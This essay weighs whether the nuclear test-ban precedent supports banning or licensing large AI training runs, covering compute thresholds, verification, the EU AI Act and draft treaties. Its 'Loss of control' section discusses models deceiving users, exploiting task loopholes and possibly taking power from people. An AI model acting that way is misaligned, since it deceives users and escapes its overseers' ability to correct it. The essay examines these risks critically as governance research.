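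The records also cover only the period before the inspection. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies to develop military applications from frontier models, citing 2024 announcements by Anduril, Microsoft and Lockheed Martin. They do not document particular operations, though they think frontier models will probably augment existing military tools. These partnerships show that a developer can train a model for the general market and later find a military use for it.

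The later work can be small. Further training on 300 million specialised tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, would take 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP on the hypothetical model. At the speed assumed above, the company's chips could do that in less than five minutes. A customer could also leave the model unchanged and give it military documents along with each question. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without another training run by spending more computation on reasoning before they answer.

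Post-training records can give fairly good evidence of what the company has worked towards so far, but an inspector cannot learn from them what the company, or a customer with access to the model, will do next.

### The four questions for each stage of training

Two acts with different purposes may be indistinguishable in their equipment, their appearance to an observer, the knowledge gained or the later use of their products. Whether training runs with different purposes can be distinguished in these ways differs between pre-training and post-training.

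A civil nuclear explosive was close to a bomb before anyone fired it. The hypothetical run uses chips and a training program, and an office-software company and an army could use exactly the same ones for pre-training. They could also use the same chips for post-training, but a military developer might build something more specific for that stage, such as a simulated weapon system for the model to practise with.

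Whether training runs with different purposes look alike depends on how much access the observer has. An outside observer cannot infer the purpose of either pre-training or post-training. Someone who can read the data can tell a protein model from a general model during pre-training, but has much less evidence for distinguishing two general models. An inspector with full records of post-training has a reasonable chance of telling an office assistant from a targeting system, but a poor chance of telling defence from attack when both need the same skill.

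Pre-training a civilian model and pre-training a military one require much the same knowledge. Engineers who have kept 10,000 chips working together for months, and have learned which mixtures of data work well, could apply almost all of what they learned to a military model. This overlap is at least as strong as the one between Plowshare's experimental explosives and weapons. The general methods of post-training carry over too, though experience training a model to handle customer complaints probably wouldn't help much in training one for air defence.

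A training run differs most from a peaceful explosion in how its product can later be used. After pre-training, nearly all of the model's possible uses are still open. Post-training narrows them somewhat, but anyone who has the parameters can train the model again.

In some cases there may be no settled purpose to discover, as was probably true of India's test in 1974. A company that pre-trains a general model is in a similar position because it hopes to sell the model for uses it hasn't yet thought of. The company might honestly say that it is training an office assistant and still sign a defence contract the following year.

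### The secrets that inspection exposes

The access that reveals most about a training run's purpose is also what a company and its government would least like to grant. Daley applies this trade-off between assurance and secrecy to a fairly modest task, checking whether a declared run stayed below a compute threshold. Monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them, how heavily it uses them and what passes over its network. One cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so this information could also reveal which sites matter for national security.

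An inspector who had to determine a training run's purpose would need much more than this, including the data and the post-training records. Daley's concern therefore applies more strongly to a rule based on purpose than to the rule he discusses, which applies whatever the purpose.

| Access | What it can establish about the hypothetical run | What it might also expose |
|---|---|---|
| Power and chips | That training is probably under way | How quickly the country can mobilise computing power |
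| Total FLOP | Its size, and that the model is probably general | The pace of the developer's work |
| Code | The kind of data and the training method | Valuable engineering techniques |
| Training data | A narrow model's field, or the absence of a subject | The developer's sources and its mixture of data |
| Checkpoints | Many of the model's abilities | The product itself, if the inspector could copy it |
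| Post-training records | What the developer had worked towards so far | Product plans and customers' needs |

Daley thinks fear of espionage and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which makes its rival more doubtful that it is complying. The rival's politicians can then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis can catch more violations, but it can also extract more secrets from apparently harmless records, including old ones that a rival has stored.

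Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitors would separate the fact they need from everything else, and the inspected side could check what they had collected and kept. O'Gara and colleagues have much the same aim in proposing to prove selected facts about a run. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced unwanted disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but he regards success against a hostile state as conjecture. His argument also rests mainly on the history of arms control, so it cannot show how much an AI inspection would reveal.

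Filtering should work best for questions with short answers, such as whether a run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. A judgement about purpose is much harder to filter, because the inspector might need to weigh a reward rule against a customer contract and a choice of data, each of which would be secret.

The evidence also has to be available in time. Daley notes that a regime gives no real warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. In the hypothetical case, signs of activity at the site would be available from the first day, and the company could show much of its data before training began. Most of the post-training records, which are the best evidence of the intended use, would not exist until the 104 days of pre-training ended. By then the company would have a general model that it could adapt to another use.

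## Whether the nuclear argument carries over to AI training

A government that cannot learn what a training run is for until the model exists could still control the run whatever its purpose, as the CTBT does with nuclear explosions. The case for banning every explosion comes down to four premises, and each has a counterpart for training:

1. The act gives whoever performs it a dangerous capability, whatever the purpose.
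2. Verifiers cannot separate peaceful acts from military ones at an acceptable cost.
3. A treaty can define the act, and verifiers can detect it.
4. The peaceful benefits that states give up are small, or states can get them some other way.

Nobody in Geneva set the argument out like this in 1996, and different governments relied on different parts of it. Stating each premise is useful because one can fail while the others hold. For example, if states would lose a great deal from a ban, the other premises may still justify overseeing the activity.

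### The capability and its purpose

The nuclear argument rests on the fact that a civil explosive would also work as a bomb. A large general training run can also produce dangerous abilities that the developer did not aim for, as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking seems to show. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls civil and military AI research "completely inseparable", which is too strong, since a model of proteins is no use for planning an air campaign. Hickey hopes that the safeguards in civil models will help distinguish them from military ones, but Klyman and Piliero point out that further training removes such safeguards cheaply.

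The bigger difference is that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as the defence scholars Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A model just above a compute threshold is therefore not much more dangerous than one just below it.

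Supporters of thresholds largely accept this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), admits that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The premise is probably true of some large training runs, but a regulator cannot tell which ones from their size.

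In one respect the premise is stronger for training, because the developer keeps a model it can copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI study, argues that no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so the best time to stop a dangerous model is before it has been trained.

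Purposes are about as hard to separate in AI training as in nuclear explosions, at least for general models, because in both cases an inspector would need to see closely guarded secrets. Hickey suggests that states examine the capabilities of each other's models under a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the treaty that allowed unarmed surveillance flights. These examinations would mostly reveal what a model can do, so they would be more useful for enforcing a rule that ignores purpose than one that depends on it.

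### The boundary of a training run

In a nuclear device, an explosion begins when the chain reaction becomes supercritical, a point that physics fixes. An experiment on the permitted side of that point in 1996 would still be on the permitted side today. But a rule on AI training has to set a threshold in FLOP. The threshold matters only because of the abilities a developer can get with that much compute, and those abilities keep changing.

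Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation each year, but estimates of the reduction differ greatly. A widely cited figure, based on models from 2012 to 2023 and on pre-training alone, is threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and estimates a 16- to 60-fold reduction a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two- and fiftyfold, but acknowledges that the guess might change from one day to the next.

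Scher and colleagues propose to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. The time until a developer could reach it at each threshold depends on how fast the requirement falls:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
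|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 20 months |

Past rates probably overstate how fast the thresholds would become ineffective under a real ban. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, including text that larger models have written for smaller ones to learn from. DistilBERT, a small model trained this way, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for 3 percent of the computation. Under a ban, developers could still use existing large models to train small ones, but they would get no larger ones. Some improvements also save a larger share of the computation in larger runs. In one comparison, a modern design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers limited to small runs would benefit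 less from such improvements.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. This would keep the limit on training effective for even longer, but it goes much further than the CTBT. India and Indonesia wanted that treaty to cover laboratory work on weapons, and the other negotiators refused, partly because nobody could verify such a rule. A ban on training above a fixed number of FLOP may not last without a similar restriction on research. The alternative is to keep lowering the limit, which Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel could do whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less computation.

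Post-training makes it harder to decide which computation the number should include. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took only 3.75 percent as much computation as its pre-training. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold from its o1 model to o3. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025) cites reports that xAI used roughly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4. Small-scale experiments suggest that developers have reason to keep raising reinforcement learning's share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share rose from about 20 percent of total computation to 28 percent as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters.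 Frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so this shows a tendency at best.

A rule therefore has to cover both pre-training and post-training, and specify how to add up the compute they use. If one company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 4 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the model's total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP even though neither company's share does. To deal with this, the MIRI proposal sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. That limit would still miss some important changes. The specialised military training in the previous section's hypothetical run took 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, under a tenth of the amount that would require approval.

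A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, whereas an explosion cannot grow once it is over. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in computation per question improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested how far using more compute at inference undermines training thresholds. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300. That is a 14-fold difference, although his summary gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. In every period he examined, extra tokens eventually stopped helping,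 and models with more training did better for any given number of tokens. He concludes that thresholds remain useful. This is a reasonable reading, although he did the work as a fellow at MIRI and his data are benchmark scores from a limited number of models.

Longer answers also take more computing. A state that uses a hundred times as much computing on each question can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model on the same chips. This would limit an attempt to automate a whole economy or army with a model from below the threshold, but it would matter much less to someone who needs a few good answers about a chemical weapon. The burden may not offer much protection for long either. Ord has argued that it will last, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

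Developers can also use the extra computation to build the next model. They run an existing model at length on many problems, keep the best answers and train a new model on them. Whether the computation used to produce those answers counts as part of the new training run is a legal question, and a developer near the limit would have a strong incentive to leave it out.

A developer might also split one run among several sites that are each too small to need monitoring. The PNET's negotiators faced a similar problem with canals, and solved it by counting charges as one group if they went off within five seconds and were close enough together. A rule this simple would not work for AI, because computers on different continents can exchange results over the internet and a developer can pause training for a month.

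Large training runs are still not hard to find today. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a rival is more likely to notice one of those than a nuclear test of a few kilograms. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes emerging support among researchers for training thresholds as a first screen, alongside rules on how developers run their models. But a definition that covers the dangerous training runs now may miss many of them within a few years, whereas a single definition of a nuclear explosion could stay in place indefinitely.

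### What each ban gives up

States lost very little when they banned peaceful nuclear explosions, since even the American gas projects had failed to cover their costs. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, still disagreed with the ban. He thought that nuclear explosions had practical and scientific uses and that it was "superstition to ban them". *International Institute for Nuclear Explosions* (McCarthy, 1996) proposed that an international institute should study them and carry out the worthwhile ones, though by then hardly any government wanted such explosions.

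Unlike peaceful nuclear explosions, AI already has many users and attracts heavy spending. ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, according to Klyman and Piliero. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data and related costs, and that Surge AI, one of the firms that sell such data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Even allowing for inflation, that revenue exceeds the total cost of Plowshare's gas experiments (about $82 million).

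These figures measure use and spending rather than benefit, and they concern existing models, which a ban on new large runs would not take away. Barnett would let people go on using them, as would Scher and colleagues. The loss would be whatever the next models would have added, such as medical discoveries or cheaper software, which nobody can measure in advance. Developers might achieve some of this without larger runs, since Epoch AI observes that abilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation.

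Better algorithms and longer thinking would therefore make a ban less of a burden on honest users, who could get more from smaller models. They would also make it less effective, because a military developer could do the same. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that if openly available models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, they are also good enough for most military functions, so controlling only the best models achieves little. A supporter of a ban has to believe that the largest training runs matter a great deal for danger and rather less for ordinary use.

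This may be true of some abilities, but a ban would still have large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed ban would give up useful capabilities and cause losses for industry and financial markets. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is lower than the computation used to train some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Barnett expects a ban to become politically harder as businesses, armies and individuals come to depend on AI and investors bet on further progress.

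Large benefits count against a ban much more than they count against oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's large training runs would bring civil benefits worth 100 and do expected harm worth 60. A ban would prevent all the harm but leave the world 40 worse off. A licensing scheme that prevented half the harm, and lost 5 of the benefits through delays and refused projects, would leave it 25 better off. If the benefits doubled, the net loss from the ban would rise to 140, while the scheme would lose perhaps 10 of the benefits and still leave the world 20 better off.

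This arithmetic leaves out an objection to licensing. In 1996, governments that had doubts about Iran's clause came to oppose it because even a strict approval procedure would have let weapons research continue. Licensed AI developers would likewise keep everything they learned from their permitted runs. The objection was stronger against nuclear explosions, because a ban could end research that almost nobody was funding. AI companies have customers and investors who will pay for their research whether or not licensing makes it respectable.

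### Loss of control

A ban could still be justified if the possible harm were large enough, and some of its supporters think AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues distinguish between AI as a tool that people may misuse and AI systems that become able to take power from people permanently. They think humanity would probably survive misuse, and they want a halt mainly because of the second danger.

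The argument for controlling AI training whatever its purpose starts from the fact that nobody can tell from a model's parameters what it will do in a new situation. Developers already fail to stop models from deceiving users or exploiting loopholes in the tasks they are given. If they used the same methods to build a system better than people at every intellectual task, it might pursue aims nobody intended, and people might be unable to stop it.

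This argument applies whatever the developer's purpose. A system that its makers could not control would be equally dangerous whether a hospital or an army had commissioned it. Like the objection to Sedan's fallout, the argument is about harm, so better ways of checking developers' intentions would not weaken it.

The danger would also change what a state gains by cheating. Secretly testing a bomb gave a state a working weapon, whereas an uncontrollable AI system would harm the state that secretly trained it along with everyone else. Governments would therefore have their own reason to obey the rule, but only if they firmly believed in the danger. Barnett expects strong incentives to build very capable models and continuing disagreement about how risky they are. A government that thinks it can control the system will see only the advantage.

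Horowitz and Kahn regard superintelligence as "an ambiguous and unproven concept". Scientists could measure Sedan's radioactive debris in Iowa, but nobody has observed an AI system taking power from humanity. Scher and colleagues rely partly on expert opinion, citing a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a remarkable level of worry in a profession, but these are still guesses. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not fully defend their claim that developers will fail to solve the problem in time.

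The sceptics' case has weaknesses too. Direct evidence of a catastrophe that people could not survive would come too late to help. The hacking abilities that AISI measured in 2026 also make it harder to dismiss dangerous AI as hypothetical, though a model that attacks a network on instruction has not escaped anyone's control. There is fairly good evidence that training often produces behaviour its designers did not want, but much weaker evidence that this would end in disaster with more capable systems. Views on a complete ban will depend heavily on how people judge the evidence for disaster.

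Even someone who accepts the danger has reason to prefer a rule covering capable general systems to one covering every large training run. Barnett would permit small runs and runs in narrow, safe fields. The argument would also no longer hold if researchers learned to build capable general systems safely, so Scher and colleagues describe the halt they propose as temporary, though they think it might have to last for decades.

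### Enrichment or detonation

The NPT permits uranium enrichment under IAEA inspection, even though enrichment can produce material for a bomb. If training a model is more like enriching uranium than like exploding a device, the nuclear precedent supports allowing training to continue under inspection.

AI training shares several features with uranium enrichment that a nuclear detonation lacks. Both take weeks or months in a large plant full of specialised machines that few countries can make, which is why Klyman and Piliero compare AI chips with centrifuges. Both also yield a valuable product that has many civil customers and that its owner can process further for military use.

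Inspectors of uranium enrichment have two advantages that inspectors of AI training would lack. They can measure how enriched the uranium is, and ordinary power stations need far less enrichment than bombs do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that civil power stations use low-enriched uranium, while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An operator who enriches to bomb grade therefore has to explain why. AI has no comparable level at which civil demand stops. Office workers and drug companies, like generals, want the most capable model they can afford.

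Inspectors can also count uranium. If a plant's records list 100 kilograms and inspectors find 90, they know something is wrong. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. They could count chips instead, as many proposals suggest, but chips are only the machines used to train and run models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that supporters of this approach also acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model to the public has no nuclear counterpart.

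Even with these advantages, the record of nuclear controls is mixed. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civil nuclear technology from 1953, probably sped up the spread of weapons, though it also led to many of the controls that later slowed it. Dozens of countries could build nuclear weapons but only ten have, which Vermeer counts as a success. He thinks a similar regime might suit AI if AI poses serious and widespread risks, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier training depends on such assets for now, but running a stolen or published model takes few resources.

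A third comparison, building a nuclear explosive, fits some training runs better than enrichment or detonation. Article II of the NPT forbids non-nuclear members to build one, even if they never set it off. Training a general model resembles building the device if the finished model can do serious damage on request, but is more like making reactor fuel if the model still needs a lot of specialised work before it is dangerous. Most models so far have probably been closer to fuel, but Mythos Preview was closer to a device because of its skill at hacking.

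The comparison therefore changes as models improve, so a regulator cannot make it once and apply the result to all training. The MIRI proposal in effect uses both precedents, since it would require inspection of mid-sized runs and ban the largest.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Many writers on AI policy think comparisons with nuclear technology do more harm than good. Horowitz and Kahn object that AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. They add that export controls work only on an input that nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium are such inputs, but smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

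Their argument about the breadth of AI's uses is the best reason to doubt that a test-ban approach would suit training. Their argument about inputs applies more to the NPT's export controls, which try to keep materials away from certain countries. The CTBT bans nuclear explosions by any country, including those with all the plutonium they want, and a ban on large training runs could bind countries that have plenty of chips in the same way. Verifying that ban would still require some control of chips, so the smuggling matters, but the ban would not depend on keeping a monopoly on them.

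The objection that bears most directly on peaceful explosions comes from Klyman and Piliero, who say that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and that AI has none. As evidence, they describe reprocessing plutonium and enriching uranium to bomb grade as steps with no peaceful purpose. That is not quite right even for reactors, because France and other countries have reprocessed spent fuel for civil power. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and military use lay. In her view, diplomats and lawyers as well as engineers drew that line, and states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones.

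Peaceful nuclear explosions are the clearest counterexample to the usual claim that civil and military uses can be cleanly separated in nuclear technology but not in AI. From 1958 onwards, engineers looked for a line between civil and military explosives and never found one that governments would accept. States eventually banned the whole category, which shows that control is possible without such a line. But they could do so because they had little use for it, and in that respect Klyman and Piliero's pessimism about AI still holds.

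Klyman and Piliero accept some control of training. They think governments can influence who builds the most advanced models by controlling chips, and they suggest that states could notify each other before large runs begin. They take the notification idea from a US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which required warning of dangerous manoeuvres. Such a rule would apply whatever the purpose of the run and would place very little burden on civil developers.

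Hatz offers the most general defence of nuclear comparisons. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on a close likeness between the two technologies. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. Some use failures as warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it seemed to preserve the American lead. Others cite that plan to show that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. A difference between the technologies can also be informative if it explains why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

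She is right that an imperfect analogy can be worth studying. Her review is weaker as evidence that the analogy works, because she included only writings that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and people who think the comparison worthless rarely write those. Her defence also does less to support using the test ban as a reason to ban large training runs. A warning or a borrowed concept can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly, but an argument that states should ban such training as they banned explosions needs premises that are true of both.

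## Exceptions and shared benefits in rules on AI training

A ban on large training runs would give up far more civil benefit than the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions did, so its supporters have a strong reason to allow exceptions. The European Union's AI Act and a draft treaty to ban superintelligence both use a computation threshold and make exceptions based on purpose. The Act exempts military systems, while the draft treaty would let some civil projects exceed its limit.

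### The European threshold and the military exclusion

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, whatever the developer's aims. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, keeps this threshold but requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

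A developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission and manage the model's risks, but may still train and sell it. These duties apply only if the developer supplies the model, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads, cloud services and APIs (connections through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) as ways of putting a model on the market. Once the Act covers a model, its developer must manage risks over the model's whole life, including its development, so the Act affects training indirectly. Al Ramiah and colleagues complain that AI governance focuses overwhelmingly on use and deployment. The European threshold fits that description fairly well, even though it measures training.

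It is less clear how the Act treats a model that only its developer uses. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that the developer builds into its own working system can count as being on the market. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, still calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but argues that it does unless the developer built and uses the model solely for scientific research.

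Article 2(3) exempts from the Act AI systems that anyone markets or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The clause mentions only systems, meaning finished applications, whereas the research exclusions also mention models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the clause and the recitals that explain it.

Suppose the company in the earlier example sells its model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to office workers in the EU. The company has the duties that come with systemic risk. It still has them if a defence ministry buys the same model and builds a targeting system on it, because only the targeting system falls outside the Act. If the company sells one system to both an army and a police force, the Act covers that system under Recital 24, but the army's own use remains exempt.

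A separate model trained only for the army is a harder case, because the exclusion does not mention models. The outcome is probably the same, since the company might never put that model on the market, and the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" therefore keeps most general models within the rules, because most have civil customers. But a purely military model of the same size is exempt, even though it could be just as dangerous in an accident.

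The incentive to lie about a project's purpose also differs from the nuclear case. A state trying to evade a ban on weapons tests would have called its explosion peaceful, whereas a company trying to evade the AI Act would have to call its system military and would then lose its civil customers in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) similarly suggests that building a second version just to escape the Act may not pay.

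Abuse is more likely where national security and policing overlap. The EU's highest court treats a threat to national security as severe and either present or foreseeable, and a threat to public security as more general. A developer can hardly apply this test when it starts selling a surveillance system, and a government may be tempted to describe border control as national security. The court also held in 2020 that national-security exceptions cover only purely governmental activity, so it may eventually narrow the Act's exclusion, which extends to private firms.

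A system's purpose may also change later. Recital 24 brings a military system under the Act when someone uses it for civil purposes, even temporarily. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports that Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital-rights group, thinks this is too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards. Those standards may make a system reliable in the field, but they are less likely to protect the people whose data was used to train it.

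The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human-rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, has no compute threshold. Its members need not apply it to activities related to protecting their national security, a looser test than the Act's "exclusively". Verfassungsblog points out that they must still respect their other human-rights obligations. The convention does not cover national defence.

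### The draft treaty's limits

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book, illustrates how governments might forbid it. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and call their numbers guesses. *Article IV* sets three levels:

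- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may carry out a training run. The limit for post-training is 10²³, and it also applies to any further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government must report the run beforehand, supply the training code and give a new international agency supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days the run may go ahead, though the agency can give itself more time.
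- Below 10²², developers need not report anything.

The hypothetical run would exceed the ban's limit thirtyfold. The limit binds governments as well as companies, and the article has no military exception.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. The drafters estimate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, but this assumes the chips run at their full theoretical speed. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical run, they would take about three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about six years to reach 10²⁴. A developer could therefore hardly break the ban with a single cluster small enough to be legally undeclared.

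The draft also removes the need to prove what a secret training run was for. Article II requires states to assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so a developer could not defend itself by claiming that it wanted a better translator.

Scher and colleagues use the same three thresholds but control the middle range more tightly. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run in writing, and developers could use only training methods on an approved list.

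### Who can grant an exception

Article IV of the book's draft allows exceptions for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", and other activities that the agency's director-general considers safe. An exempt run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, but only if two-thirds of the agency's Executive Council agreed. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but no member would have a veto.

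If all 15 members vote, an exception needs ten votes and six members can block it. The CTBT is much stricter, since a review conference can recommend allowing peaceful explosions only by consensus, and a single vote against the resulting amendment defeats it. A consensus rule on the council would let any one member block an exception.

The difference in practice could be very large. Suppose that each member independently had a one-in-ten chance of opposing any given request. Consensus would then approve only about a fifth of requests:

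0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

The two-thirds rule would approve more than 99 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because real governments vote in blocs, but they suggest that a consensus rule is close to a ban without exceptions.

| Rule | Who can block an exception | What the rule protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of a council of 15 | Any six members | Worthwhile projects, from obstruction by a few governments | A large coalition exempts its own projects, over the objections of its rivals |
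| Consensus of a council of 15 | Any one member | The general ban, and each member's security | One government blocks a useful project or demands something in return |
| Scher and colleagues' veto | The United States or China | The two countries with the most advanced AI | The two agree to exempt themselves, and other countries cannot stop them |

On the book's council, the United States and China could be outvoted 13 to 2 on an exception. Neither country is likely to accept this, since each would worry most about what the other's allies might do with an exempt model. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the council would at first consist of only these two countries. A technical body could grant exceptions for activities that its director considers safe, and either country could veto an exception.

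The book's draft also has a loophole in its voting rules. The council can change the compute thresholds by a simple majority of the members present and voting, if the director-general proposes the change. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could raise the limit for every developer worldwide, whereas exempting a single cancer project might take ten votes. The drafters were probably thinking of urgent reductions, which the director-general can impose for 30 days without a vote, but the rule also allows increases.

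Scher and colleagues' veto causes the opposite problem, because an urgent reduction would lapse after 30 days if either the United States or China refused to extend it. A veto over changes mostly protects a ban on nuclear explosions, but a limit on training has to keep falling, so a veto could gradually make it useless. A better rule would make the limit easy to lower and hard to raise, but neither draft does this.

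### Whether a medical exception brings the problem back

Many specialised medical models would not need an exception. Even the largest of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models falls below the reporting threshold. A few specialised models do reach the limit. The American company EvolutionaryScale reported in 2024 that training its ESM3 protein model took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could examine such a model's training data to confirm which field it was made for.

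A developer would gain most from an exception by claiming that medicine needs a much larger general model, trained on textbooks, web pages and code. Inspectors are also least able to establish a training run's purpose in this case. If the council allowed 10²⁶ FLOP for medical work, a developer that lied about its purpose would get a hundred times the computation that the ban permits.

The negotiators of the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET) faced the same problem in the 1970s, and eventually gave civil explosions the same cap as weapons tests. The book's draft cites the 1974 cap on weapons tests as a precedent for its thresholds, but its medical exception would create the kind of higher civil limit that the PNET negotiators could not make safe.

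Even an honest developer would have the model after training, and adapting it to military work might take too little computation to require a report. A purpose exception therefore brings back much of the original problem when the exempt model is general, and somewhat less of it when the model is narrow.

There is still a good case for letting developers apply for exceptions. Governments that expect to lose valuable medicines or safer cars are less likely to join a ban, and more likely to leave it when a promising project appears. An application procedure also gives inspectors much better evidence than they would have if they discovered a suspicious data centre, because the developer has to show its code and data before training starts. The council can refuse an unconvincing application.

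An exception would do the least damage if it depended on facts that inspectors can check, such as whether the training data contains only protein sequences or road scenes, and who will hold the finished model. The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of the types and quantities of chemicals works similarly. A general model should not qualify just because its developers sincerely want to cure disease.

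### Sharing the answers and keeping the model

An exception allows a country to train its own model. Under Article V of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state would instead carry out the explosion for a customer and keep control of the device. Similarly, AI companies already keep a model's parameters on their own computers and sell access to its answers. An agreement could require the holders of the most capable models to offer this service to other countries under supervision.

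Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining their agreement. Their preamble is modelled on the NPT's, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members. The agreement's preamble refers only to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, so it would not oblige anyone to provide anything. Both drafts would bar countries outside the treaty from supervised AI activities and from owning chips that could lead to superintelligence.

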